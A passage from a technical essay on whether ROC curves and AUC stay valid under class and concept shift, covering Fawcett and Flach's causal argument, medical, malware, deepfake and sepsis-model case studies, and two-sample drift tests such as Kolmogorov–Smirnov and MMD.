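The last two rows illustrate the original complaint. The base rate rises from 25% to 40% in both, but the AUC falls when the cause is better weather and rises when it is more free time. The curve would stay the same only if a change in one cause came with a specific change in the other. If she became free on 80% of days, the weather would have to be pleasant on 71.4% of them. Fawcett and Flach accept this part of the argument.

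Her rule for playing never changed. A classifier given both inputs would have had an AUC of 1 throughout, so the damage comes from a cause of the class that is missing from the classifier's inputs. On a pleasant day, the chance of golf equals the chance that she is free, which fell from 50% to 31%. Adding the missing cause helps less when the class depends partly on chance. In example B, the AUC fell even though the classifier assigned every patient the correct risk.

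### When the class causes the inputs

Fawcett and Flach's main counterexample is an infection that causes fever, coughing and weakness. As it spreads, more people have those symptoms, but an infected person is as likely to cough as before, so the true positive rate stays the same. Their other example is a production line for fluorescent tubes, where an underheated element leaves an uneven coating. As the elements age, they fail more often and the line produces more faulty tubes, but faulty tubes give the same abnormal test readings as before. In both cases, the natural change has the same effect as drawing more cases from one class and leaving the other alone.

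They add the caveat that organisms mutate and equipment can degrade in new ways. A similar caveat applies to the negatives. Suppose a screening rule flags anyone with a cough, and 80% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people cough. The AUC is 0.85. If hay fever doubles the share of uninfected people who cough, the AUC falls to 0.80, even though the organism is the same and no more common than before.

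Fawcett and Flach also concede the point about subclasses, using the example of fraud on mobile phone accounts. Legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, and fraudsters have their own subgroups. If a promotion attracts mostly teenagers, legitimate behaviour as a whole changes even though each kind of customer behaves as before. This is the mechanism of example A. It arises in many domains, though Fawcett and Flach treat it as a complication in one. Infections have early and late stages, and tubes can have more than one fault, so in practice the reply supports reusing a curve only while the mix of subclasses within each class also stays the same.

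It can also be hard to say which way the causation runs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues adopted Fawcett and Flach's two types of domain but put credit card fraud among those where the inputs cause the class. Fawcett and Flach had put phone fraud, a nearly identical problem, in the opposite group because fraudsters produce the behaviour. For stolen cards, it seems more natural to say that the fraud causes the behaviour. But if a company labels an account fraudulent once it has missed three payments, the behaviour determines the label. A team can avoid some of this argument by asking whether it expects what fraudulent accounts look like to stay fixed, or the chance that an account with given behaviour is fraudulent. Only the first assumption ensures that the ROC curve stays the same.

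### How well the distinction predicts medical results

Fawcett and Flach ended by asking critics how often the assumption fails in practice and with what consequences. Medicine has the most data on this because researchers often retest published prediction models on other patients.

Van Amsterdam restates the 2005 argument in causal terms. If two hospitals differ only in how common each cause is, a model that predicts an effect from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol, should stay calibrated while its AUC changes. Most prognosis is of this type. Most diagnosis instead infers a cause from its effects, and a model that does this should keep its AUC between the same hospitals but lose its calibration.

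To test this, van Amsterdam took 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models from a published review. For each study, he measured the change in AUC as a percentage of the original AUC's margin over 0.5. A fall from 0.80 to 0.74, for example, is a loss of 20%. The variance of these changes was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

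The direction agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 studies tested diagnostic models, of which there were 11. The comparison also doesn't separate real changes from sampling noise, so differences in study size could account for part of the ratio. Van Amsterdam himself thinks the sorting of models may be too crude. Many diagnostic models include age, which is a cause of disease, not a symptom. Some predictors are neither cause nor effect. Yellow fingers are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both, so if smoking habits change, the AUC and the calibration may both change.

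The accuracy of diagnostic tests varies between populations more than the infection example suggests. Doctors call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third found that sensitivity or specificity was associated with prevalence. In the pooled data, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point of additional prevalence. At that rate, a test moved from a population with 5% prevalence to one with 25% would lose 2 to 10 percentage points of specificity. One explanation is that many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure. Where the disease is common, a larger share of the people below the cut-off are only just below it, so a larger share of them get false positives.

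Patient characteristics can matter more than prevalence. The same article reports an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose ratio of true positive rate to false positive rate was 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100–140 mm Hg and 3.8 in people with pressure of 141–240 mm Hg. A clinic that starts to see more patients with high blood pressure should therefore not expect the old curve to hold, even if prevalence stays the same.

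### Whether the better classifier stays better

A team might accept that the AUC will change but still use the old data to choose between two classifiers. Movahhedrad and colleagues studied when that choice still holds if the proportions of groups, such as sites or tasks, change but each group itself stays the same.

Take again their constructed classifier, which is perfect within each group but ranks different groups by number. If group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the cases and half of each group is positive, a random positive and a random negative come from the same group with probability $\sum_g q_g^2$, and the classifier ranks them correctly. When they come from different groups, it is right half the time. Hence

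$$\mathrm{AUC}=\sum_g q_g^2+\tfrac12\Big(1-\sum_g q_g^2\Big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sum_g q_g^2,$$

which agrees with the earlier figure of 0.667 for three equal groups. Now compare this classifier with a rival whose AUC is 0.708 in every group and every mix. The first classifier wins in each group alone, and it wins on every mix of two groups, where its AUC is at least 0.75. It loses when all three groups are equally common. Checking groups one by one, or even two at a time, would have missed this.

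Such reversals also occur with real scores. Movahhedrad and colleagues reanalysed 11,019 answers that the language model Stable LM 2 12B had given in four question-answering tasks. Thirty-five methods had scored how likely each answer was to be wrong, giving 595 pairs of methods to compare. On the half of the data reserved for confirmation, one method beat the other within all four tasks in 239 pairs. In 66 of these pairs, the method that lost within every task had the higher AUC on some mix of the tasks. Mixing two tasks was always enough to produce the reversal, so the harder three-group case did not arise.

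The reversals arose largely because scores from different tasks were on different scales. When Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score with its rank within its task, all 66 reversals disappeared. Many also depended on how answers were marked. In one pair, the method that won every task by at least 0.087 lost by 0.123 on a chosen mix. Under marking rules suited to each task, it won on the same mix by 0.216. Of the 62 reversals they found in one half of the data, only 13 held up in the other half, used for confirmation, under all three ways of marking.

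The results for an image classifier were more reassuring. The test set, ImageNet-C, contains photographs with 15 types of artificial damage, grouped into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital distortion. The task was again to detect the classifier's errors, and 18 comparisons were made between confidence scores. In 15 comparisons, one score won in every family, and all 15 winners kept their lead on the confirmation images for every possible mix of families. When each damage type was treated as a separate group, one score won in every group in 14 comparisons. Ten of these winners kept their lead on every mix, one lost by at least 0.05 on some mix, and three cases remained undecided.

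Error rates differ between groups in these data, so many of the mixes also change the base rate, but the constructed example shows that a comparison can reverse even when the base rate is constant. How often this would happen in ordinary use is unknown, because two collections of data are too few to estimate it and some of the mixes may never occur.

### Questions to ask before deployment

Without any assumption about how new data will differ from old, there is no limit to how badly a model can do, as *Causality matters in medical imaging* points out. Causal reasoning helps by identifying the special cases in which results carry over. For an ROC curve, a team can look for them with a few questions:

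1. Does the class produce the inputs, do the inputs produce the class, or does something else produce both? If people who know the domain disagree, the team should not assume that the curve is safe.
2. Which causes of the class are missing from the inputs, and could they change? The golfer's diary is one.
3. What kinds of case make up each class, and what would make one kind grow faster than the others? A marketing campaign or a new referral rule can do this, and the negatives need as much attention as the positives.
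4. Does anyone gain by making positives look different? Fraudsters do.
5. Does the score depend on how people have handled the case, for example on signs of treatment? Those habits can change while the disease stays the same.
6. Has anyone measured the AUC in places with different base rates?

Van Amsterdam's theory helps answer the last question. If a diagnostic model's AUC was the same in several places while its calibration changed, the places differed and the curve still carried over. If both stayed the same, the places may have been too similar to show whether the curve would carry over to a different one.

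### Reweighting the known subclasses

When the reference data record the kind of each case, a team can test how future mixes would affect the curve. It measures the AUC for each kind of positive against each kind of negative, chooses the shares it considers plausible, and combines the results with the mixture formula. It can use the same shares to calculate the new true and false positive rates at the current threshold. If only the mix of positives can change, the AUC is a linear function of the shares, so the worst case lies at the edge of the plausible range. If the mixes of positives and negatives can both change, independently and without limit, the worst case is the lowest AUC for any pairing of a positive kind with a negative kind.

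Chest X-rays show why this is worth doing. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, usually treated with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier with an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. About 80% of the positives in the test set had a drain, so most had already been treated, but the dangerous cases are the untreated ones. A hospital that used the classifier to find new cases would have far fewer drains among its positives.

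Before reweighting figures like these, a team should check that they reproduce the overall AUC. These give $0.8\times0.94+0.2\times0.77=0.906$, but the reported value is 0.87. The figures therefore cannot all refer to the same films with the same negatives, and a forecast built on them would be unreliable.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports AUCs for another pneumothorax classifier of 0.81 overall, 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. If both subset figures use the same negatives, the AUC is $0.77+0.08w$, where $w$ is the share of positives with a drain, and the overall figure implies a share of 50%. The AUC would be below 0.79 if the share were under 25%, and 0.778 if it were 10%. A change in this share alone could not take the AUC below 0.77.

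Rebalancing a test set can also explain an old result. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a pneumothorax classifier had significantly different AUCs for men and women when the test set contained the natural share of chest drains for each sex. When the shares were made equal, the difference was no longer significant. A small gap may remain, but a hospital would probably have been wrong to expect the original gap everywhere the classifier was used.

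Sometimes the exercise finds little to worry about in the summary figure and more at the operating point. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip fracture classifier with a sensitivity of 0.981 overall and 0.900 for subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the positives. Sensitivity for the other fractures must then be about 0.986. If subtle fractures rose to 30%, overall sensitivity would be about 0.960. That sounds like a small loss, though it would double the number of missed fractures, from 19 to 40 per 1,000. (The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the 0.900 is itself uncertain.)

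Reference data seldom have labels for every kind of case that matters. To identify these kinds, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried having a radiologist define them in advance, having a radiologist look through the classifier's mistakes for a pattern, and grouping the cases automatically. They discovered the problem with drains by looking through the mistakes. Grouping the cases automatically also revealed it, producing a high-error cluster in which 17% of cases had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On a set of bone X-rays, however, automatic grouping failed to separate the kinds a radiologist had identified.

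None of these methods can find a kind of case that does not exist yet. To estimate the effect of such cases, a team can assume that the new positives will look exactly like negatives and so have an AUC of 0.5. If they made up 20% of positives, an AUC of 0.81 would fall to $0.8\times0.81+0.2\times0.5=0.748$.

### Simulating a change in the causes

Reweighting leaves each kind of case unchanged, so it can't show what happens when the way the inputs lead to the class changes. To study that, a team can build a causal model of the data, alter one relationship and generate new cases. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) does this with a survey of mental health among technology workers. The classifier predicts whether a respondent has sought treatment and relies heavily on whether the respondent says that mental health problems interfere with work.

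They used an algorithm to infer which survey answers influence which others, then fitted a regression to predict each answer from its causes. They checked that data generated from the resulting model resembled the real survey and that the classifier performed about equally well on both. Then they supposed that people whose work suffers become less inclined to seek professional help. To simulate this, they reduced only the coefficients for the effect of work interference on treatment, in 20 steps, to half their original size.

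The classifier's AUC fell from 0.847 to 0.743. Precision fell below 0.7, the minimum Lafrance and colleagues had chosen, when the link was about 35% weaker. Across 50 repetitions, the 95% interval for this breaking point was 21% to 44%, and they advise treating it as an order of magnitude. They describe the true positive rate as stable, but in their results table it falls from 0.833 to 0.733. Treatment influenced nothing else in the model, so the distribution of the survey answers used as inputs did not change, and tests on those inputs did not reliably detect the weakening. The share of simulated respondents who sought treatment stayed at roughly half, so this is close to example C.

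The simulation depends on the causal model being right. Lafrance and colleagues assume that no unmeasured factor influences several answers at once and that the regressions have a simple linear form. They also required the algorithm to treat seeking treatment as an effect of the other answers, never a cause, although treatment could well change how much a person's problems interfere with work. This assumes an answer to the question on which Webb and Ting disagreed with Fawcett and Flach, and a survey taken at one point in time cannot confirm it. The breaking point is also specific to the scenario, so a team still has to identify possible changes and decide how large they could plausibly be.

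## How large the losses have been in deployed classifiers

Fawcett and Flach left open how often the classes change in a way that harms the ROC curve, and how much they harm it when they do. Documented drops in AUC range from zero to more than 0.5. The largest come from detectors of malware and machine-generated media, where people keep producing new kinds of positives. Hospital models have mostly lost less, and some of their largest drops came from a new record system or a different definition of the disease.

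A change in the base rate alone cannot move the AUC, so any fall larger than sampling noise means that the scores in at least one class have changed. The cases themselves may still be the same, since staff may have started to record the same patients differently, or researchers may have defined the positives differently or collected the new cases in another way. Few studies rule out all of these explanations. Most also test research models on later data, because classifiers in use are harder to get access to. The main exception is a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals have used.

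### Malware from later years

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. They labeled an app malicious if at least four antivirus engines had flagged it and benign if none had, and discarded apps flagged by one to three. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for testing, and then ran the detectors on later years without retraining.

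| Detector | AUC, 2013–14 | AUC, 2016–17 | AUC, 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.996 | 0.741 | 0.780 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.992 | 0.778 | 0.769 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.989 | 0.752 | 0.791 |
| Neural network | 0.995 | 0.827 | 0.840 |

These figures are averages over years and over five training runs, so they can hide large changes from one year to the next. The LightGBM figure for 2016–17 has a standard deviation of 0.24. If the five runs agreed closely, a spread that wide over two years means an AUC above 0.9 in one year and below 0.6 in the other. Haque and colleagues report a sharp drop in performance between 2016 and 2017, so the detector probably still worked in 2016 and was close to guessing a year later. If so, a test in 2016 would have greatly overstated its performance in 2017.

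At a fixed threshold, LightGBM missed 1.7% of malware at first, 51% in 2016–17 and 64% from 2018 on. Its false positive rate fell over the same periods, from 2.7% to 1.9% and then 1.3%. As in example A, but on a larger scale, the negatives looked much as before while a growing share of the positives looked like negatives.

The data on malware families support that reading. In 2013 about 3% of the malicious apps belonged to no family shared with another app in the collection. By 2017 the proportion was 42%, and by 2021 it was 84%. But the detectors did better in 2019–2022 than in 2017 and 2018, when fewer of the malicious apps were one-offs, so the share of one-offs can't be the whole story. (The measure that recovered was the F1-score, which combines precision with the true positive rate. Malware was also more common in the data for 2019–2022, which by itself raises precision.)

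The base rate of malware in these data fell from 51% among apps from 2013 to 22% among those from 2017 and 1.6% among those from 2024, mainly because Haque and colleagues could not find enough recent malware that met their criterion. This shortage makes the later figures less reliable. The collection has only 23 malicious apps from 2025, yet that year seems to count as much in the average as 2020, which has 46,355. The labels also depend on antivirus engines, which may not yet recognize some of the newest malware.

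Haque and colleagues repeated the experiment on API Graph, an older collection, and the AUC hardly fell. LightGBM, trained on apps from 2012, had an AUC of 0.989 on apps from 2013, 0.959 on apps from 2014 and 0.957 on apps from 2015–2018. The two collections cover some of the same years, so the size of the loss depends heavily on which apps the researchers collected.

Even in API Graph, where the area under the ROC curve fell only slightly, the share of malware that LightGBM missed rose from 22% to 48% between 2013 and 2014, and its false positive rate rose from 0.33% to 0.48%. Because both rates got worse, no change of threshold could restore the old operating point. The curve had dropped at its left end, where a malware detector has to operate, and that end contributes very little to the area.

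### Fakes from newer generators

The positives for a deepfake detector are images, video or audio made or altered with AI, and they change with every new generator. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested nine openly available detectors on a collection of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. They compared the results with each detector's AUC on the academic test data from its original publication. They also fine-tuned each detector on 60% of the new collection and tested it on the rest.

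| Medium | Detector | AUC on original test data | AUC on 2024 media | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
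| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The main results come without confidence intervals, though falls of this size are hardly a matter of noise. (The paper's abstract gives the average loss for video as 50%. The figures in the table come to 41%.)

The loss cannot all be attributed to newer generators, because the comparison combines the passage of time with a change from laboratory to field data. The academic sets were never a sample of what a deployed detector receives. Most of the field media came from a website to which journalists, fact-checkers and later the public sent items they wanted checked, often because they could not tell whether the item was real. The genuine items are therefore unusually suspicious and the fakes unusually convincing, so both classes differ from those in the academic data. The field media also contain features that the academic sets lack, such as text laid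 over images.

One result does suggest that newer generators contributed to the losses. Two of the video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other videos. After fine-tuning, the gap shrank to 5.4%.

Fine-tuning also helps to distinguish between two explanations from the worked examples. In example B, the classes had become harder to tell apart and no classifier could have done better. That cannot be the main explanation for the audio detectors, which recovered to about 0.9 after training on new examples, so the recordings still contained enough information to separate real from fake. (The audio labels are a weak point here. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace the source of a recording, they called it fake only if they could hear signs of it and at least two commercial detectors agreed, which favours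 recordings that detectors can already catch.)

Other systems separated these images well, despite the low AUCs in the table. The best commercial detector reached an AUC of 0.90. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports 0.915 on the same 1,975 images for a detector that its developers keep updating. The developers tested their own system. It did worse than specialized detectors on older face-swap videos, so its AUC also depends on the kind of fake.

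*PulseGuard* (2026) provides a cleaner test of how changes in the positives affect AUC. DeepFakesON-Phys, a detector from the era of face swaps, had a reported AUC of 0.999 on a standard set of swapped faces. On 3,171 newer fake videos of talking faces and 100 genuine videos, its AUC was 0.576. The 95% interval is roughly 0.52 to 0.63 by a standard approximation, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of genuine videos. The AUC was 0.716 for fakes from one generator and 0.384 for fakes from another, which means the detector usually scored a fake from the second generator as more likely to be genuine than a real video. If the genuine videos were the same in both comparisons, as seems likely, only the fakes can account for the difference between the two AUCs.

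### New record systems and changed tests

In 2008 the intensive care units of a Boston hospital replaced their record-keeping software, which changed the code for every measurement. Heart rate, for example, went from 211 to 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues measured how this affected models that predict whether a patient will die in intensive care. They used 21,877 stays between 2001 and 2012 from MIMIC-III, a public research database for which they had obtained the real dates. For each test year, they retrained the models on all earlier years.

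The AUC of a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, fell by as much as 0.29 from its first test year to its worst. When clinicians' knowledge was used to group the old and new codes for the same measurement, the largest fall was 0.06. The largest falls without and with this grouping were 0.13 and 0.01 for logistic regression, 0.22 and 0.13 for one kind of neural network, and 0.18 and 0.07 for another.

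Both versions of each model were tested on the same patients in the same years, so a change in the base rate of death, or in how ill the patients were, would have affected both. Most of the loss must therefore have come from changes in how the data were recorded. The loss that remains after grouping is a rough upper limit on the harm from changes in patients and care. Even that limit is probably too high, because picking the worst of several years also captures noise.

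It is still a concept shift in the sense used here, because the model's inputs changed for patients who die and for those who survive. But the hospital needs a different remedy, a table that translates old codes into new ones. It would learn only that something was wrong from a new sample of patient outcomes.

With the same data, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on the ungrouped inputs when researchers ignored dates and shuffled all years together. Its AUC averaged 0.76 when they tested it year by year on future data.

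Smaller changes in hospital routine can also lower a classifier's AUC, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated the deployment of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. At one hospital, the number of BNP tests (for a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for a marker of blood clots) that doctors ordered changed at different times. After these changes, the AUC fell by 0.09 for patients with circulatory diseases, 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases and 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system.

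The standard deviations of these changes are between 0.02 and 0.06, but they describe how much the results varied when the researchers trained the same model again from different random starting points. They leave out the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients. The text also singles out six diagnosis groups from 16, and the worst of many groups will tend to look worse than they are. Some of the shifts coincided with changes in the share of patients who died, so the base rate was not always constant, and a shift in who came to the hospital could have caused both. (The paper is also inconsistent about which of the two tests changed in 2015 and which around 2018.)

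Subasri and colleagues report that updating the model whenever their monitoring detected a shift raised the AUC by 0.44 during the COVID-19 pandemic, compared with not updating it. This figure needs particular caution because it is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the model without updates would have averaged 0.56 at best, yet the same paper gives AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main diagnosis groups on test data from 2019 and 2020.

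### A sepsis model and its definitions

In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

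The two AUCs measure different things, although this became a well-known example of a model that failed when others tested it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while his team used a clinical definition of sepsis and its onset. The gap between the AUCs therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change of label, and the two figures alone can't show how much each contributed. Other outside tests of the same model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

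Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) show how much the definition of sepsis can matter. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, they ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals and scored the results against three official definitions.

| Definition | Mainly used for | Share with sepsis | AUC (95% interval) |
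|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 (0.84–0.86) |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) |

The patients and the model are the same in every row. If a hospital switched from SEP-1 to the Adult Sepsis Event, the model's AUC would fall by 0.09, almost as much as in example A, without any change in the hospital's patients, records or software.

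The measured AUC also depends on how researchers count cases. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at four health systems. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 when they counted each hospital stay once and 0.72 when they counted every prediction during the stay separately. At Emory, the figures were 0.90 and 0.76. Comparing an older per-stay AUC with a newer per-prediction AUC would therefore show a loss even if the model's performance had not changed.

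### Cases where the AUC held

With definitions and counting kept the same, the second version of Epic's sepsis model performed about as well at four outside health systems, with 227,091 encounters in total, as Epic had reported. Epic's reported AUCs were 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites of its own.

| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUC (95% interval) | Score that catches 60% of sepsis | Specificity at that score |
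|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 14 | 0.83 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 7.1% | 0.85 (0.85–0.86) | 29 | 0.88 |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 (0.90–0.91) | 37 | 0.94 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 (0.92–0.93) | 35 | 0.96 |

Sepsis was as common at each site as it had been historically. The first version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Each site had tuned the second version on its own past patients before using it. This probably explains part of the improvement, and it means the four rows are for four slightly different models.

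The threshold transferred between hospitals much less well than the AUC. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss most of its cases or give its staff far too many alarms, even if its AUC was just as high.

The AUC was higher where sepsis was rarer, more likely because of the mix of negatives than because of the base rate. At Emory and MetroHealth half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less, so many of their patients must have gone home quickly, and a model can easily rank a patient with a minor complaint below one with sepsis. Figures from Dutta and colleagues support this explanation. In their hospitals 68% of encounters ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. The overall AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted to the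 hospital from the emergency department. A hospital that used the model only for admitted patients should expect the lower figure.

Dutta and colleagues also looked for a decline over time and found no week-to-week drift in the model's AUC between March and August 2024. The hospitals had trained the model on patients from January to May 2023. Clinicians never saw the scores, so the scores could not have changed their behaviour. With about 240 cases of sepsis a week, each weekly AUC is uncertain by roughly 0.03 in either direction. A large fall would have been obvious, but a slow decline of 0.01 or 0.02 might not have been. The test also gives little evidence about any change between the training period and March 2024.

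A model's calibration can get worse even when it still ranks patients about as well as before. Davis and colleagues followed, over nine years, models that predict kidney injury in hospital patients. According to Nestor and colleagues' summary of the work, performance stayed largely the same while calibration got worse for several types of model. Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared mammography scanners. Models like these would mislead hospitals that use the predicted risk itself, for example to decide who needs a kidney specialist, even though the old AUC was still about right.

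Some changes that sound alarming produced no detectable shift in the data. Subasri and colleagues found none after two of the Toronto hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, with a more sensitive one in 2015. Their comparison of the pandemic with the years before it also showed no shift overall, though a two-week moving window detected one in April 2020, during the first lockdown. These results concern the model's inputs and outputs, so they do not prove that the AUC stayed the same. Inputs can also change without a noticeable change in performance. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which followed chest X-rays through the arrival of COVID-19, concluded that monitoring a model's performance is a poor way to find out whether its inputs have changed.

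### How often it happens

These cases cannot answer Fawcett and Flach's first question, because nobody drew them at random. A paper about a detector that collapsed is easier to publish than one about a detector that still works. Researchers who build test collections also have a reason to look for failure. Haque and colleagues present the larger losses on LAMDA as a point in its favour over API Graph, and Chandra and colleagues wanted their collection to be difficult. The finding that the sepsis model had not drifted takes up one sentence in a paper about something else. How many similar findings stayed in a drawer is anyone's guess. (Companies that discover a loss in their own product have little reason to publish it, which works the other way, but probably not enough to restore the balance.)

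A better estimate would come from comparing many pairs of populations without first checking which of them cause trouble. As late as 2023, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reported that the effect of changing data on models for tabular data, such as census records or credit files, had received little attention, although banks and hospitals rely on these models. One of the larger efforts since then is *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 pairs of places in three American datasets on income, moving house and public health insurance. Pairing each of 51 places with every other, in both directions, in all three datasets gives the same number, so the pairs were probably not picked for their failures.

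The paper divides shifts into those in the inputs, $P(x)$, and those in the posterior, $P(y\mid x)$. According to the paper, shifts in the inputs dominate in work on images and language, and far fewer researchers have studied shifts in the posterior. This matters for choosing a remedy, but it doesn't show how often an old ROC curve fails, because either kind of shift can lower the curve, as in examples B and C, or leave it intact. Differences between places at one time may also be larger or smaller than the changes in one place over a few years.

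To find out how often ROC curves become invalid, someone would have to list a set of classifiers when they are deployed, measure all of them again after a fixed time using the same definitions, and publish every result. The 1,170 validation studies that van Amsterdam analysed come closest to this in medicine, but researchers chose which models to retest.

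## Testing for change without labels

Nobody knows how often ROC curves fail, so a team has to check its own. Inputs and scores are available before labels, so most teams can start by comparing unlabelled deployment data with the reference data. The usual tool is a two-sample test, which measures how different two sets of cases are and flags differences larger than chance would explain. Common choices are the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a kernel test called maximum mean discrepancy, and a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes DomainSAT, a toolbox that includes all three.

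### One feature or score at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of a single number, such as the age of an account or the classifier's score. For every value $z$, it takes the share of reference cases at or below $z$ and the share of deployment cases at or below $z$. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

$$Z=\sup_z\,|F_{ref}(z)-F_{dep}(z)|.$$

If both sets come from the same distribution, $Z$ has a known distribution, which gives the alarm threshold. With $n$ cases in each set and a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, or 0.061 for 1,000 cases. (For a feature with categories, such as country, a chi-squared test on the counts does the same job.)

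In example A, where 40% of the fraud shifted to a new scheme, the score distributions before and after the change differ most at a score of 0.9. Before the change, 76.2% of accounts scored below 0.9, compared with 78.0% afterwards. This gap of 0.018 reaches the test's threshold only when each window, or batch of cases, holds about 11,300 accounts. Even then, sampling noise could hide the change almost half the time.

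The share of accounts above the fraud team's threshold is a slightly better signal here. It falls from $p_1=0.1486$ to $p_2=0.1317$. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change, each window needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 6{,}600$$

accounts. A window of that size contains about 264 accounts from the new scheme, and the classifier misses some 221 of them. If only 1% of accounts were fraudulent, the same change among the frauds would take about 510,000 accounts per window to detect. Windows in practice can be far smaller. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares monitoring libraries on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, which can reveal only much larger changes than this one.

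### Many features

A team that tests every feature separately will get false alarms unless it uses a stricter threshold for each test. With 22 independent features and a false alarm rate of 5% for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{22}=68\%$. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, so a feature counts as changed only if its p-value is below $0.05/22=0.0023$. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. The correction keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5% however the features depend on each other, but it makes real changes harder to detect. Repeating the tests every week can still produce two or three false alarms a year.

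In the mental health simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, for example, the distribution of the survey answers stayed the same at every step, so any alarm from testing them was false. At 9 of the 21 steps, at least one of the 22 features had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. The lowest p-value at any step was 0.006, so the Bonferroni correction would have removed all nine alarms. Lafrance and colleagues attribute these alarms to chance, but eight of them came from age, whose p-value never rose above 0.23, so the simulated ages probably differ slightly from the reference ages.

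They also tried a monitor that raised an alarm when the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, exceeded a fixed threshold of 0.1. It raised an alarm at 14 of the 21 steps because they applied the threshold to the largest of 22 noisy values. A third monitor, which measured how well a few combined features could reconstruct the data, never raised an alarm, even as the AUC fell.

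### All features together

Testing features separately can also miss a change in how they combine. Suppose half of all accounts are new, half send large payments, and the two are unrelated. Later, all the new accounts send large payments and none of the old ones do. Each feature has the same distribution as before, so testing one feature at a time can't detect the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It needs a kernel, a function that gives a similarity near 1 to cases that are close together and near 0 to cases that are far apart. A common choice is $k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\sigma}$, with $\sigma$ set to the median distance between cases in the pooled data. The statistic is then

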